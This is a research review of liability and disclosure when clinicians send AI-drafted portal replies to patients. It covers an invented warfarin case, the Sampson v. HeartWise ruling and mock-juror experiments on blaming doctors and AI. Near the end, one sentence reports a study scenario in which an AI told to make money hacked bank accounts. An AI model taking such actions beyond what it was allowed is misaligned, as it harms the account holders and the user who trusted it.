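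*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests a graded approach. Patients may not need individual notice when AI corrects the grammar of text that a clinician has approved, but they should know about an interactive chatbot or a risk estimate made for them. An AI-drafted reply falls somewhere between these cases. The review's questions include whether the output reaches the patient and whether it changes the information or recommendation. A draft about ibuprofen reaches the patient and may well change the information or recommendation they receive.

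The American Medical Association's *AMA AI state advocacy and policy priorities* (2024) also ties disclosure to risk. It suggests that tools whose output a physician checks may need less disclosure than a portal message written solely by AI. But it calls for disclosure where AI affects medical decisions at the point of care, and for patients to be able to request a further review by a licensed clinician, which would let them act on what they are told. Without that option, patients learn of a decision the hospital has already made, though 63% of the adults in the Pew survey wanted more say over AI in their care.

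A notice might also help patients catch errors. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan are better able to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report mistakes. The warfarin patient might ask whether the system had access to the other hospital's prescriptions, which could prevent a bleed.

### What could go wrong with routine notices

Patients may think no doctor read the message, as some of the Irvine physicians feared. The Duke notice said that Dr. T had checked the text, but people still felt slightly less cared for. A patient who distrusts the reply might ignore good advice or call the clinic to confirm it, though participants in the Duke experiment could do neither.

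Notices could also shift the work of catching errors from clinicians to patients. A patient usually writes because she doesn't know the answer, so she can't easily judge whether the reply is right, and patients who read poorly or are very ill will find it harder still. A nurse who knows that every message carries a warning may feel a little less need to check each one herself. This is conjecture, but a hospital could test it by comparing how many planted errors its staff catch with and without a notice on the message.

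If notices appear on everything, patients may stop reading them. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare disclosure will mean little to patients and that a full explanation of the technology may overwhelm them.

A more specific notice would avoid some of these problems. It could say that software drafted the reply from the patient's record at this hospital, that a named nurse checked it, and that the patient should write back if she takes medicines from anywhere else. It would ask her only about something she may know better than the clinic.

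### Does a notice protect the clinician?

Telling patients that an AI drafted the reply helps a clinician mainly against the accusation that she concealed the AI's role. It does little against a claim of negligence, because disclosure doesn't make up for approving the ibuprofen draft without looking at the medication list. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* similarly calls consent to AI "a process rather than a liability waiver".

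A notice that AI drafted the reply could help a patient who sues. If it also says that a physician reviewed and edited the message, the patient has a reason to rely on the advice, and her lawyer could contrast that statement with a time stamp showing that the draft was open for four seconds. The hospital might argue that she should have double-checked a message she knew AI had drafted, but that argument is harder to make if the same notice told her that her doctor had already checked it.

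Providers who leave out a required notice risk state enforcement. In California, physicians answer to their medical board and licensed facilities to the state. In Texas, if a provider doesn't fix a violation of House Bill 149 within 60 days of a warning, the attorney general can seek a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable. The Texas law doesn't give patients a right to sue over a missing notice.

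A patient could instead claim that she never gave informed consent. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some American jurisdictions require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would have disclosed, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would have found significant. The surveys would help her more under the second standard. She would usually also have to show that knowing about the AI would have changed what she did, such as by leading her to ask a pharmacist before taking the ibuprofen. That may be harder to prove than her doctor's failure to look at the medication list.

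## Who is liable when a reviewed AI reply harms a patient?

In the United States, the clinician who approved the reply is the easiest person to hold liable, and her employer often pays. It is harder to hold the software's maker liable. These are predictions from general legal principles, because no American court appears to have published a decision about an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

An invented case shows how the principles would apply. A 68-year-old woman takes warfarin, which her clinic prescribes and lists in her record. An urgent care centre gives her trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can greatly strengthen warfarin's effect, for a bladder infection. She asks her doctor through the portal whether she can take it with her other medicines. The AI drafts a reply telling her that it is safe and that she should finish the course, and her doctor sends it unedited. Six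 days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. A doctor who had checked would have suggested another antibiotic or arranged an early test of how fast her blood was clotting.

Language models have made this kind of mistake. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil. Taken together, the two drugs can cause dangerously low blood pressure. The test used an older model, and current ones probably do better.

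### How much case law is there?

Mello and Guha's 2024 brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some outside health care. Few of the 51 concerned AI specifically. The journal article behind the brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), calls the signals from case law "somewhat faint". A law firm's 2026 overview, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, still finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. Some newer lawsuits, such as the one reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, concern a chatbot that people consult directly.

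The lack of decisions doesn't show that AI drafts are harmless. Mello notes in training slides titled *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that few negligent injuries become claims. Most claims settle without a published opinion. The warfarin patient may also not know that software wrote the reply. She would sue over her doctor's bad advice, and her lawyer might learn about the AI only when the hospital handed over its records.

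Mello and Guha sort the medical cases into those involving software that manages care or resources, software that clinicians consult when making decisions, and software inside devices. A drafting tool partly fits each of the first two groups, because it sorts messages and suggests medical advice for a doctor to consider. The courts in their review didn't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a drug-ordering system from the 2000s could affect a case about a language model, even if the comparison is poor.

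### Did the doctor fall short?

Duty is the easy part of the claim to prove, because the woman was already the doctor's patient. A colleague covering the inbox would almost certainly owe her the same duty after replying to her.

The parties would argue about whether the doctor breached the duty of care. Sending a draft unedited isn't negligent in itself, since a doctor who checks a draft and finds it correct has nothing to edit. The patient's expert witness would probably testify that a competent doctor would have opened the medication list, seen the warfarin, and either recognised the interaction or looked it up.

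The doctor might answer that her colleagues approve drafts the same way. She could cite Biro's simulation, in which nearly every physician sent a flawed reply. Whether this defense helps depends partly on the state. Courts have traditionally measured doctors against the customary practice of their specialty. Mello notes that the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, adopted a stricter test in 2024. Under that test, care must meet the standard the profession regards as competent, and a doctor can't defend poor care by showing that many others provide it.

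Even under the older test, the simulation would be weak evidence for the doctor. It found that physicians often miss errors, but she would need to show that reasonable doctors don't check for interactions when a patient on warfarin asks about a new drug. She would struggle to find an expert to testify to that.

### "The software wrote it"

This defence is weak because the patient is suing the doctor for telling her, under the doctor's own name, that the antibiotic was safe. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* compares a doctor who negligently uses a flawed AI recommendation to one who misreads a diagnostic test. People in the industry expect courts to take the same view. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that in most states the provider remains "the liable party" when using an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability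 battle over medical AI is coming*).

A doctor can sometimes argue that nobody could have known the AI was wrong. Mello and Guha think patients will find it hard to prove that a clinician's trust in a particular output was unreasonable, because AI models are opaque. That is a serious obstacle when the output is a number a nurse can't recalculate, such as a 22% risk of sepsis. It matters much less here, because the doctor could have looked up whether the sentence about the antibiotic was true.

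Her defence is stronger if the software misled her about the facts, for example by displaying "no interactions found" when no check had run. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the cases in Mello and Guha's review, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. A doctor misled this way may still have been careless, but she has a much better argument that the developer should share the blame.

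If the warfarin was missing from the list because another hospital had prescribed it, the clinic might have to explain the omission. Etkin and Joralemon note that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, already requires clinicians to ask about everything a patient takes, including supplements and herbal remedies.

Ignoring the software also has risks. If the draft had warned about bleeding and the doctor had deleted the warning, she could fare worse with a jury, judging by the research described in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Etkin and Joralemon add that failing to consult AI at all might one day count as malpractice. That seems more plausible for a program that checks drug interactions than for one that writes letters.

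### Did the reply cause the bleed?

The patient must show that she probably wouldn't have bled if the doctor had answered properly. A blood test on admission would be important evidence. If her blood was clotting far more slowly than it should on her usual dose of warfarin, the antibiotic is a likely cause. If the result was in her normal range, the ulcer may have bled for some other reason, and the claim could fail even though the advice was wrong.

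If she took her first tablet before the reply arrived, she can still argue that a correct answer would have made her stop.

The doctor's lawyers would probably also blame the urgent care clinician who prescribed the antibiotic and the pharmacist who dispensed it, since both had a chance to notice the problem. Both may owe part of the compensation, but the doctor would normally still be liable for her own mistake, because an injury can have several legal causes.

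Mello raises a harder question about causation: if clinicians make fewer mistakes with AI than without it, would the patient have escaped injury without the tool? The answer matters little in the claim against the doctor, because the court compares her with a doctor who checked the reply. It would matter if the patient claimed that the hospital should never have bought the software, because the hospital could then argue that a tired doctor typing her own reply might have made the same mistake.

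### What the access log could show

Federal security rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patients' data. In practice, the record system logs who opened which part of a chart and when. A lawyer who obtained the log for the warfarin reply might find something like this:

| Time | Action by the doctor |
|---|---|
| 4:41:07 pm | Opens the patient's message, with the AI draft beside it |
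| 4:41:15 pm | Chooses to start from the draft |
| 4:41:19 pm | Sends the reply |
| 4:41:22 pm | Opens another patient's message |

The doctor spent 12 seconds on the reply. If the message and the draft came to 150 words, reading both carefully would have taken about 35 seconds. The log also has no entry for the medication list. The missing entry may be worse for her than the 12 seconds, because it suggests she didn't make the one check that would have prevented the harm. Without the log, the jury would have to rely on her memory of one message among hundreds.

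She might have a good explanation, such as that the medication list was visible beside the message without a click, or that she had looked at it that morning while refilling a prescription. Her lawyer should therefore ask for the whole day's log. She could also say that she knew the patient's medicines by heart, but then she would have to explain why she approved the antibiotic knowing the patient took warfarin.

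A long review time is weak evidence in the doctor's defence, since a draft can stay open while she takes a phone call. The measured time also depends on which clicks mark the start and end of the review. An expert who used the San Diego trial's rule would report eight seconds of reading and four of writing, even if the doctor was still reading during those four seconds.

The log alone won't show what the software wrote, so the hospital must also have kept the original draft and the message that went out. Mello advises health systems to document an AI tool's inputs, outputs and versions, along with clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. But a doctor who wrote down her reasons for every refill would lose the time the tool saved her. It would be more realistic to add a short note, only on messages about drugs, that she had checked for interactions, and such a note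 would have helped her here.

### What a medical board could do

State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them, but they can't award the patient money. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set out its view of AI in April 2024 in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The federation advises the boards, which make their own decisions.

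The federation holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give her reasons, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A board could therefore act even if the patient had not bled. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why. She violates her professional duties if she applies no human judgment to the output.

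By that measure, the warfarin doctor has a serious problem, because if a board asked why she thought the antibiotic was safe, she would have to admit that she had relied on the draft. The federation also wants scrutiny to increase as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine, so a board should care more about her reply than about a careless message on clinic opening hours.

The guidance is stricter than negligence law in one respect. The federation says doctors should be held accountable for any harm that results from their use of AI, whereas a court would normally find a careful doctor not liable if the record had misled her. The patient's lawyer might cite the guidance as a sign of what the profession expects, but it wouldn't settle the standard of care.

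The guidance may soon change. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. The workgroup will build on the 2024 policy and focus on AI that works with little or no physician supervision, so it may have less to add about replies that a physician has approved.

### The employer

If the doctor is an employee, her employer is vicariously liable for her negligence. But a hospital usually isn't liable for the negligence of a doctor who is an independent contractor. The patient could then rely on apparent authority, which can make the hospital liable if it led the patient to believe that the doctor was acting on its behalf. A reply sent through the hospital's portal, under the hospital's logo, would help the patient's case.

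The patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence. Courts already allow such claims when a hospital appoints an incompetent doctor to its staff or fails to supervise its clinicians. Hospitals have also been sued over software. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha describe, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. That difference can matter a good deal, since many states set extra requirements for malpractice suits, such as an expert's sworn statement at the start, and some cap the damages.

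The warfarin patient's lawyer would ask how the hospital chose the tool, including whether anyone tested it on questions about drug interactions or asked the vendor how often it got them wrong. The lawyer would also examine how the hospital configured it. If the staff who wrote the prompts forgot to include the medication list, the model had no information about the warfarin. An instruction like Emory's to leave out precautionary advice might have removed a sentence about getting a blood test. The doctor couldn't have told from the draft that the list was missing from the prompt or that the instruction was there.

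The hospital may be most exposed to liability if it failed to monitor how its doctors reviewed drafts. If the logs showed that doctors typically approved drafts in ten seconds, and nobody checked those logs until a patient bled, they would be evidence against the hospital as well as the doctor. The federation's guidance recommends that whoever selects AI tools for clinical decisions should train physicians to use them, give them access to performance reports and review the tools regularly. A hospital that did none of this would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

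The hospital would probably reply that it required a doctor to check every draft and that this doctor didn't. This is a good argument against her, but it is a weak defense for the hospital because one party's foreseeable carelessness doesn't usually excuse another's. The hospital required the check because it expected some drafts to be wrong, and since Biro's simulation it has also had reason to expect that reviewers will miss many of the errors.

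For many patients, the direct claim won't be worth the trouble. If the doctor is an employee and was plainly negligent, vicarious liability already makes the hospital pay, and a dispute over prompts and testing would only add the cost of expert witnesses. The direct claim matters most when the doctor is a contractor, or when she acted reasonably but the hospital's set-up misled her.

### The developer

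The patient might be able to sue both the company that built the drafting tool and the one that supplied the language model. She could bring a product liability claim, but would have to convince the court that the tool is a product. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object. In a non-medical case in Mello and Guha's review, a court dismissed design-defect claims, reasoning that algorithms aren't products and that liability might interfere with free speech.

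A more recent ruling favours patients. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a design-defect claim, according to Etkin and Joralemon. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeal court could review the ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it. The chatbot's messages also reached its user with no professional in between.

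In most states, the patient would also have to show that a reasonable and safer design was available. This requirement defeats many claims about software, because people can prove that a program made a mistake but not which flaw caused it. The warfarin patient, however, could argue that the tool should have run every draft that mentions a drug through interaction-checking software, which hospitals have used for decades. She would not have to explain why the model wrote what it did.

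The Food and Drug Administration's approval of a device can block some injury claims in state courts. But the agency oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, as Bettelheim (2026) notes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The developer of a drafting tool that the agency never reviewed couldn't use this defence.

The developer may have a better defence in the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for drug companies. Under it, a company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor about a drug's risks doesn't have to warn each patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass on what matters. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may also protect developers whose AI reaches patients through a clinician. But it covers only claims about missing warnings, so it wouldn't defeat the argument that the tool needed an interaction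 check.

Some scholars doubt that the doctrine suits generative AI at all. It assumes that doctors are well placed to judge a product's risks, but *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a busy clinician may be less able than the developer to detect a fabrication that reads well. This argument is only partly convincing in the warfarin case. The doctor should know more about warfarin than a software company, but she may not know whether the model had read the medication list. She wouldn't learn this from a general notice that drafts may contain errors, so the patient could argue that the developer hadn't adequately warned even the doctor.

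Developers also protect themselves through their licences. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) warns that standard terms often disclaim the developer's liability and may make the buyer responsible for monitoring the tool and training its users. It reports that, under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT, users "must not use" the output in making medical decisions. The patient never agreed to these terms, so they can't by themselves take away her right to sue. But the terms can influence a court's view of what the developer undertook to do, as they did in Alabama.

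### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went for a heart check in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. They chose a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family physicians, that used a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces the state supreme court's opinion of May 2023.

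The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. Employees there entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal", and no independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he didn't believe HeartWise received the ultrasound images, and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. Sampson collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

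His widow sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The supreme court partly reversed that decision:

| Claim | Supreme court's ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissed | Diagnosis was the doctors' job, and the widow had no evidence that HeartWise did its own job badly |
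| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | Its website may have helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissed | He was already there when he saw its sign and brochures |

The licence left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court relied on this in deciding that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and referring patients to specialists. It said HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software, but the widow hadn't alleged a failure in either. Her own cardiologist said he wasn't criticising HeartWise, and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a program meant for people in their fifties. The court added that her complaints concerned medical care, which falls under a state malpractice law that both sides agreed didn't apply to HeartWise.

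Summaries of the case tend to omit these details. Bettelheim reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors, but omits the court's other reasons and the surviving fraud claim. Mello and Guha write that the case against the doctors could go to trial because they should have questioned the software's result or reached the right answer themselves. The court gave only the procedural reason, and two justices dissented on that point because the widow hadn't raised the error in the trial court.

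The court didn't decide whether the doctors were negligent or whether the software was a product. It also didn't decide whether HeartWise had designed its program negligently, because the widow's complaint never alleged that. The decision therefore gives developers only limited protection. The warfarin patient could allege from the start that the drafting tool was badly designed, and find an expert to say that it should have checked for interactions. She might still lose, especially in Alabama, but the 2023 decision doesn't rule out her claim.

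Courts in other states don't have to follow Alabama's. Mello and Guha found that some of those courts had allowed negligence claims against software developers, and they expect a developer's liability to vary with the state and the contract.

### Who pays in the end?

If the patient settles with the hospital, the hospital may be able to recover some of the money from the developer through an indemnification clause. Mello and Guha suggest a clause under which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse.

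The warfarin case shows how hard such a clause can be to apply. The hospital would call the false draft an output error, and the developer would call sending it unread misuse, because the doctor was supposed to check it. Both would be right, so unless the contract says how to divide the cost when the draft is wrong and the review is careless, the hospital and the developer may end up in a second lawsuit. Agreeing on percentages in advance would be a simple fix, but a developer confident of its licence terms has little reason to offer any.

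Mello and Guha thought in 2024 that hospitals could demand better terms because so many developers were competing for their business. Hospitals may have less bargaining power over a drafting tool built into their record system, because that system would be very expensive to replace. Mello also advises hospitals to require developers to carry enough insurance, since a promise from a start-up with no money is worth very little.

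The doctor's malpractice insurance, which she buys herself or gets through her employer, normally pays for her lawyers and for any settlement or award, up to a limit. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the country, told Physicians Practice (2026) that doctors bear the primary legal risk because they sign the record and make the clinical decision.

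If the doctor's policy doesn't mention AI, she has a good argument that it covers the warfarin reply, because answering a patient is an ordinary professional service. An AI exclusion could change that, depending on its wording. If it removed cover for any claim "arising from the use of generative AI", she might have to pay for both her defence and the settlement. If it applied only to advice no clinician had reviewed, it probably wouldn't affect her, though the insurer might ask whether 12 seconds counted as a review. It isn't clear how common either kind of exclusion is in malpractice policies, so a doctor who uses AI drafts should ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers them.

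The American Medical Association wants legislators to shift more of the cost to vendors. For now, even a fully insured doctor bears some of the consequences. An insurer that pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before letting a doctor join their staff. The entry remains even if the hospital recovers its money through an indemnification clause.

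## How do juries divide blame between a doctor and an AI?

The doctor who approved the warfarin reply would probably never face a jury. Only a fraction of American malpractice suits get that far, but what each side expects a jury to do affects what they will settle for, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Suppose both sides value the patient's injuries at $400,000. Before legal costs, her claim is worth about $200,000 if they think she has a 50% chance of winning, and $300,000 if they think she has a 75% chance. Liability is also likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice and which tools hospitals adopt, according to *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021).

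There are hardly any real verdicts to study, so researchers have asked members of the public to read about an invented malpractice case and judge it as jurors would. These mock jurors have usually been harder on a doctor who rejected an AI's correct advice than on one who made the same mistake as the AI.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and his colleagues published one such experiment in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer, and the patient died. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the 1,334 participants answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted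 as siding with the patient.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed. The last column shows how often at least seven of 12 such people would initially side with the patient if each decided independently.

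| What participants read | Sided with the patient | Majority of 12 for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% | 39% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | 33% | 7% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% | 92% |

The last column is only an illustration, because a jury's verdict can differ from its first vote. Still, it suggests that a shift of 23 points among individuals could decide a large share of trials. The smaller gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that an AI's mistake helps a radiologist who made the same one. Bettelheim reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when it had not.

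The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Hearing it may have persuaded participants that some bleeds are hard to see. For a radiologist who overruled the AI, the relevant figure is the share of its alarms that are false. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were more forgiving there too. Bernstein suspects that without such figures, people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". A defence lawyer can use them only if someone has measured them and the judge lets the jury hear them.

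### A second look at the scan

In a 2026 follow-up in Nature Health, Bernstein's team tested whether a different reading routine would protect the radiologist. In their hypothetical case, an AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist disagreed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In half of the versions, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other half, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

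Penn State reports that in a study of 282 participants, nearly 75% of those who read about a radiologist reading a scan once thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read about two readings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is odd because the radiologist who read the scan once had contradicted the AI.

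The careful radiologist looked twice and also looked before the AI did, so the experiment can't show which of these jurors gave credit for. A version in which the radiologist looks twice, both times after the AI's result, would separate the two. The difference also matters for patients. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who decided before seeing the AI's suggestion were no more accurate, so a routine that impresses jurors may not prevent many injuries.

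### Accepting and rejecting advice

Tobia and colleagues tested a situation that Bernstein's radiologists were never in, where a doctor gives a treatment because an AI recommended it. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks. In the scenario, a doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the woman was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

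In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| Dose given | AI recommended it? | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

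In the rows marked "yes", the AI's advice was wrong for this patient and the doctor followed it. In the other two rows, the doctor rejected advice that was right. Participants therefore judged doctors less harshly for following the AI's wrong advice than for rejecting its right advice. In 2020, the AI's backing raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points, more than the 0.68-point gain from giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one.

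The order of the ratings was the same in 2023, and Tacconelli and colleagues regard this as a successful replication. But the AI's backing made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. People may have become less impressed by AI in those three years. The later experiment also used a different survey panel and more explicit instructions for participants to imagine themselves as jurors, which might account for some of the drop.

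The researchers also presented the case to 248 doctors at German academic hospitals. These doctors were more lenient than the American public and thought accepting nonstandard advice from the AI was about as reasonable as accepting standard advice. If American doctors think the same way, a doctor who followed an AI might find it fairly easy to get a colleague to testify for her. Real jurors would hear an expert from each side, and neither experiment tested how that affects their judgment.

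### The bind

A doctor looks careless if she overrides an AI that proves right, because the correct answer was in front of her, and passive if she follows one that proves wrong. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes an article in JAMA Health Forum in which Christopher Myers and two colleagues call this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to avoid errors but to know when to ignore it, often without being able to see how it reached its answer.

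The two mistakes don't seem equally risky, though. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that following the machine appears to be the safer choice legally, and the mock juries mostly agree. How much safer depends on the chance of harm as well as on the jury:

chance of being found liable = chance of harm × chance that jurors blame the doctor for it

Suppose the AI's plan has a 5% chance of harming the patient and the doctor's own plan has a 4% chance. If the brain-bleed percentages applied, following the AI would carry a 2.5% risk of liability (5% × 0.50) and overriding it a 2.9% risk (4% × 0.729). The doctor would be legally safer with the plan that is worse for the patient. Her own plan would carry the lower liability risk only if it were about a third less likely to cause harm than the AI's. The percentages come from radiology, but Tobia and colleagues make the same general point that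 a doctor who is confident the advice is dangerous should reject it, whatever jurors think of rejections.

The doctor can also try to avoid the choice by ordering more tests. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. This also causes patients anxiety and adds to their bills. Defensive medicine is already common without AI. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, found that 76.6% had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of possible litigation, including 83% of those who knew a colleague who had been through a lawsuit and 54% of the rest. An AI alarm would give such doctors another possible problem to rule out. In a portal conversation, they might suggest a blood test or an appointment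 they consider unnecessary, though nobody has shown that fear of liability changes what doctors write.

### Blame for everyone else

Participants in these experiments could judge only the doctor, so their answers don't show how they would divide blame. The JAMA Health Forum article cites research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than health care organisations, AI vendors or regulators. It attributes this to a belief that the doctor controls how the technology is used. That is a fair description of a doctor reading a draft, but doctors have little control over the vendor's settings or the hospital's prompts.

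*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarises surveys in which physicians were more inclined than the public to hold developers and institutions liable. It also cites evidence that people blame institutions more when AI was involved in the harm. The total amount of blame isn't fixed, so a jury could blame the hospital more for using AI without blaming the doctor any less.

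Some people blame the AI itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. However, the user hadn't asked for the hacking, whereas a doctor who sends an AI's draft has approved the harmful text.

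A court can't order an AI to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they place on an AI. They asked 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to divide fault in invented cases among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked for a new division.

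One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of this shift was unavoidable, because the three remaining shares had to add up to 100%. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or the user received a larger share than they would have if all three had been scaled up in proportion.

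The result should worry both doctors and patients, because when a doctor reviews an AI's reply, the doctor is the user and the patient is the victim. But none of the four cases involved a doctor. In the closest one, a man got an AI diet plan from a friend, followed the friend's added advice to fast, and damaged his kidneys. Participants assigned him 64% of the fault on average, but he had ignored a printed warning and kept quiet about a kidney condition. The warfarin patient acted carefully by asking her doctor. Any fault jurors assigned to her would normally reduce her compensation, and in some states a share of half or more would leave her with nothing.

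Nguyen and colleagues also explained such cut-offs to some participants and showed them what each division of blame would mean in dollars. Very few then changed their division enough to move a party across a cut-off. One who did lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

### Would jurors treat a message the same way?

A radiologist and an AI can each read the same scan, and jurors can compare their answers. When a doctor reviews an AI's draft reply to a patient, the record contains the final reply and perhaps the original draft and an edit history. If she sent the draft unchanged, there may be no record of her own opinion. If the hospital deleted the draft, jurors might not learn that she and the AI had disagreed.

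Agreement with the AI is also weaker evidence that a mistake was hard to avoid when the doctor is reviewing the AI's draft. If a radiologist and an AI separately miss the same bleed, jurors can infer that it was hard to see. But when a doctor approves an AI's false sentence about an antibiotic, the AI's mistake may have caused hers, so it isn't evidence that the interaction was hard to find. Jurors might therefore be less lenient with her than the 50% figure implies.

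The chemotherapy experiment looks more encouraging for a doctor who followed bad advice, but the AI in that experiment had all the relevant regulatory approvals, and the doctor had reviewed the patient's file. The warfarin doctor spent 12 seconds on the reply and didn't open the medication list.

Overriding an AI's draft reply could look worse to a jury than overriding an AI's reading of a scan. Suppose the draft told the patient to get a blood test within a few days, and the doctor deleted that sentence to keep the message short. A lawyer could show the jury the sentence with a line through it. The deletion might have been reasonable at the time, but without a note explaining it, jurors would see only that the doctor had removed advice that would have helped.

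Error rates helped the radiologists but might hurt a doctor who sent a bad draft. A radiologist has a reason to overrule an AI that often raises false alarms. If one draft in 14 is dangerous, a doctor has a reason to check them all, and a lawyer would ask why she didn't. If the hospital knew the rate and hadn't told her, it would have to explain why.

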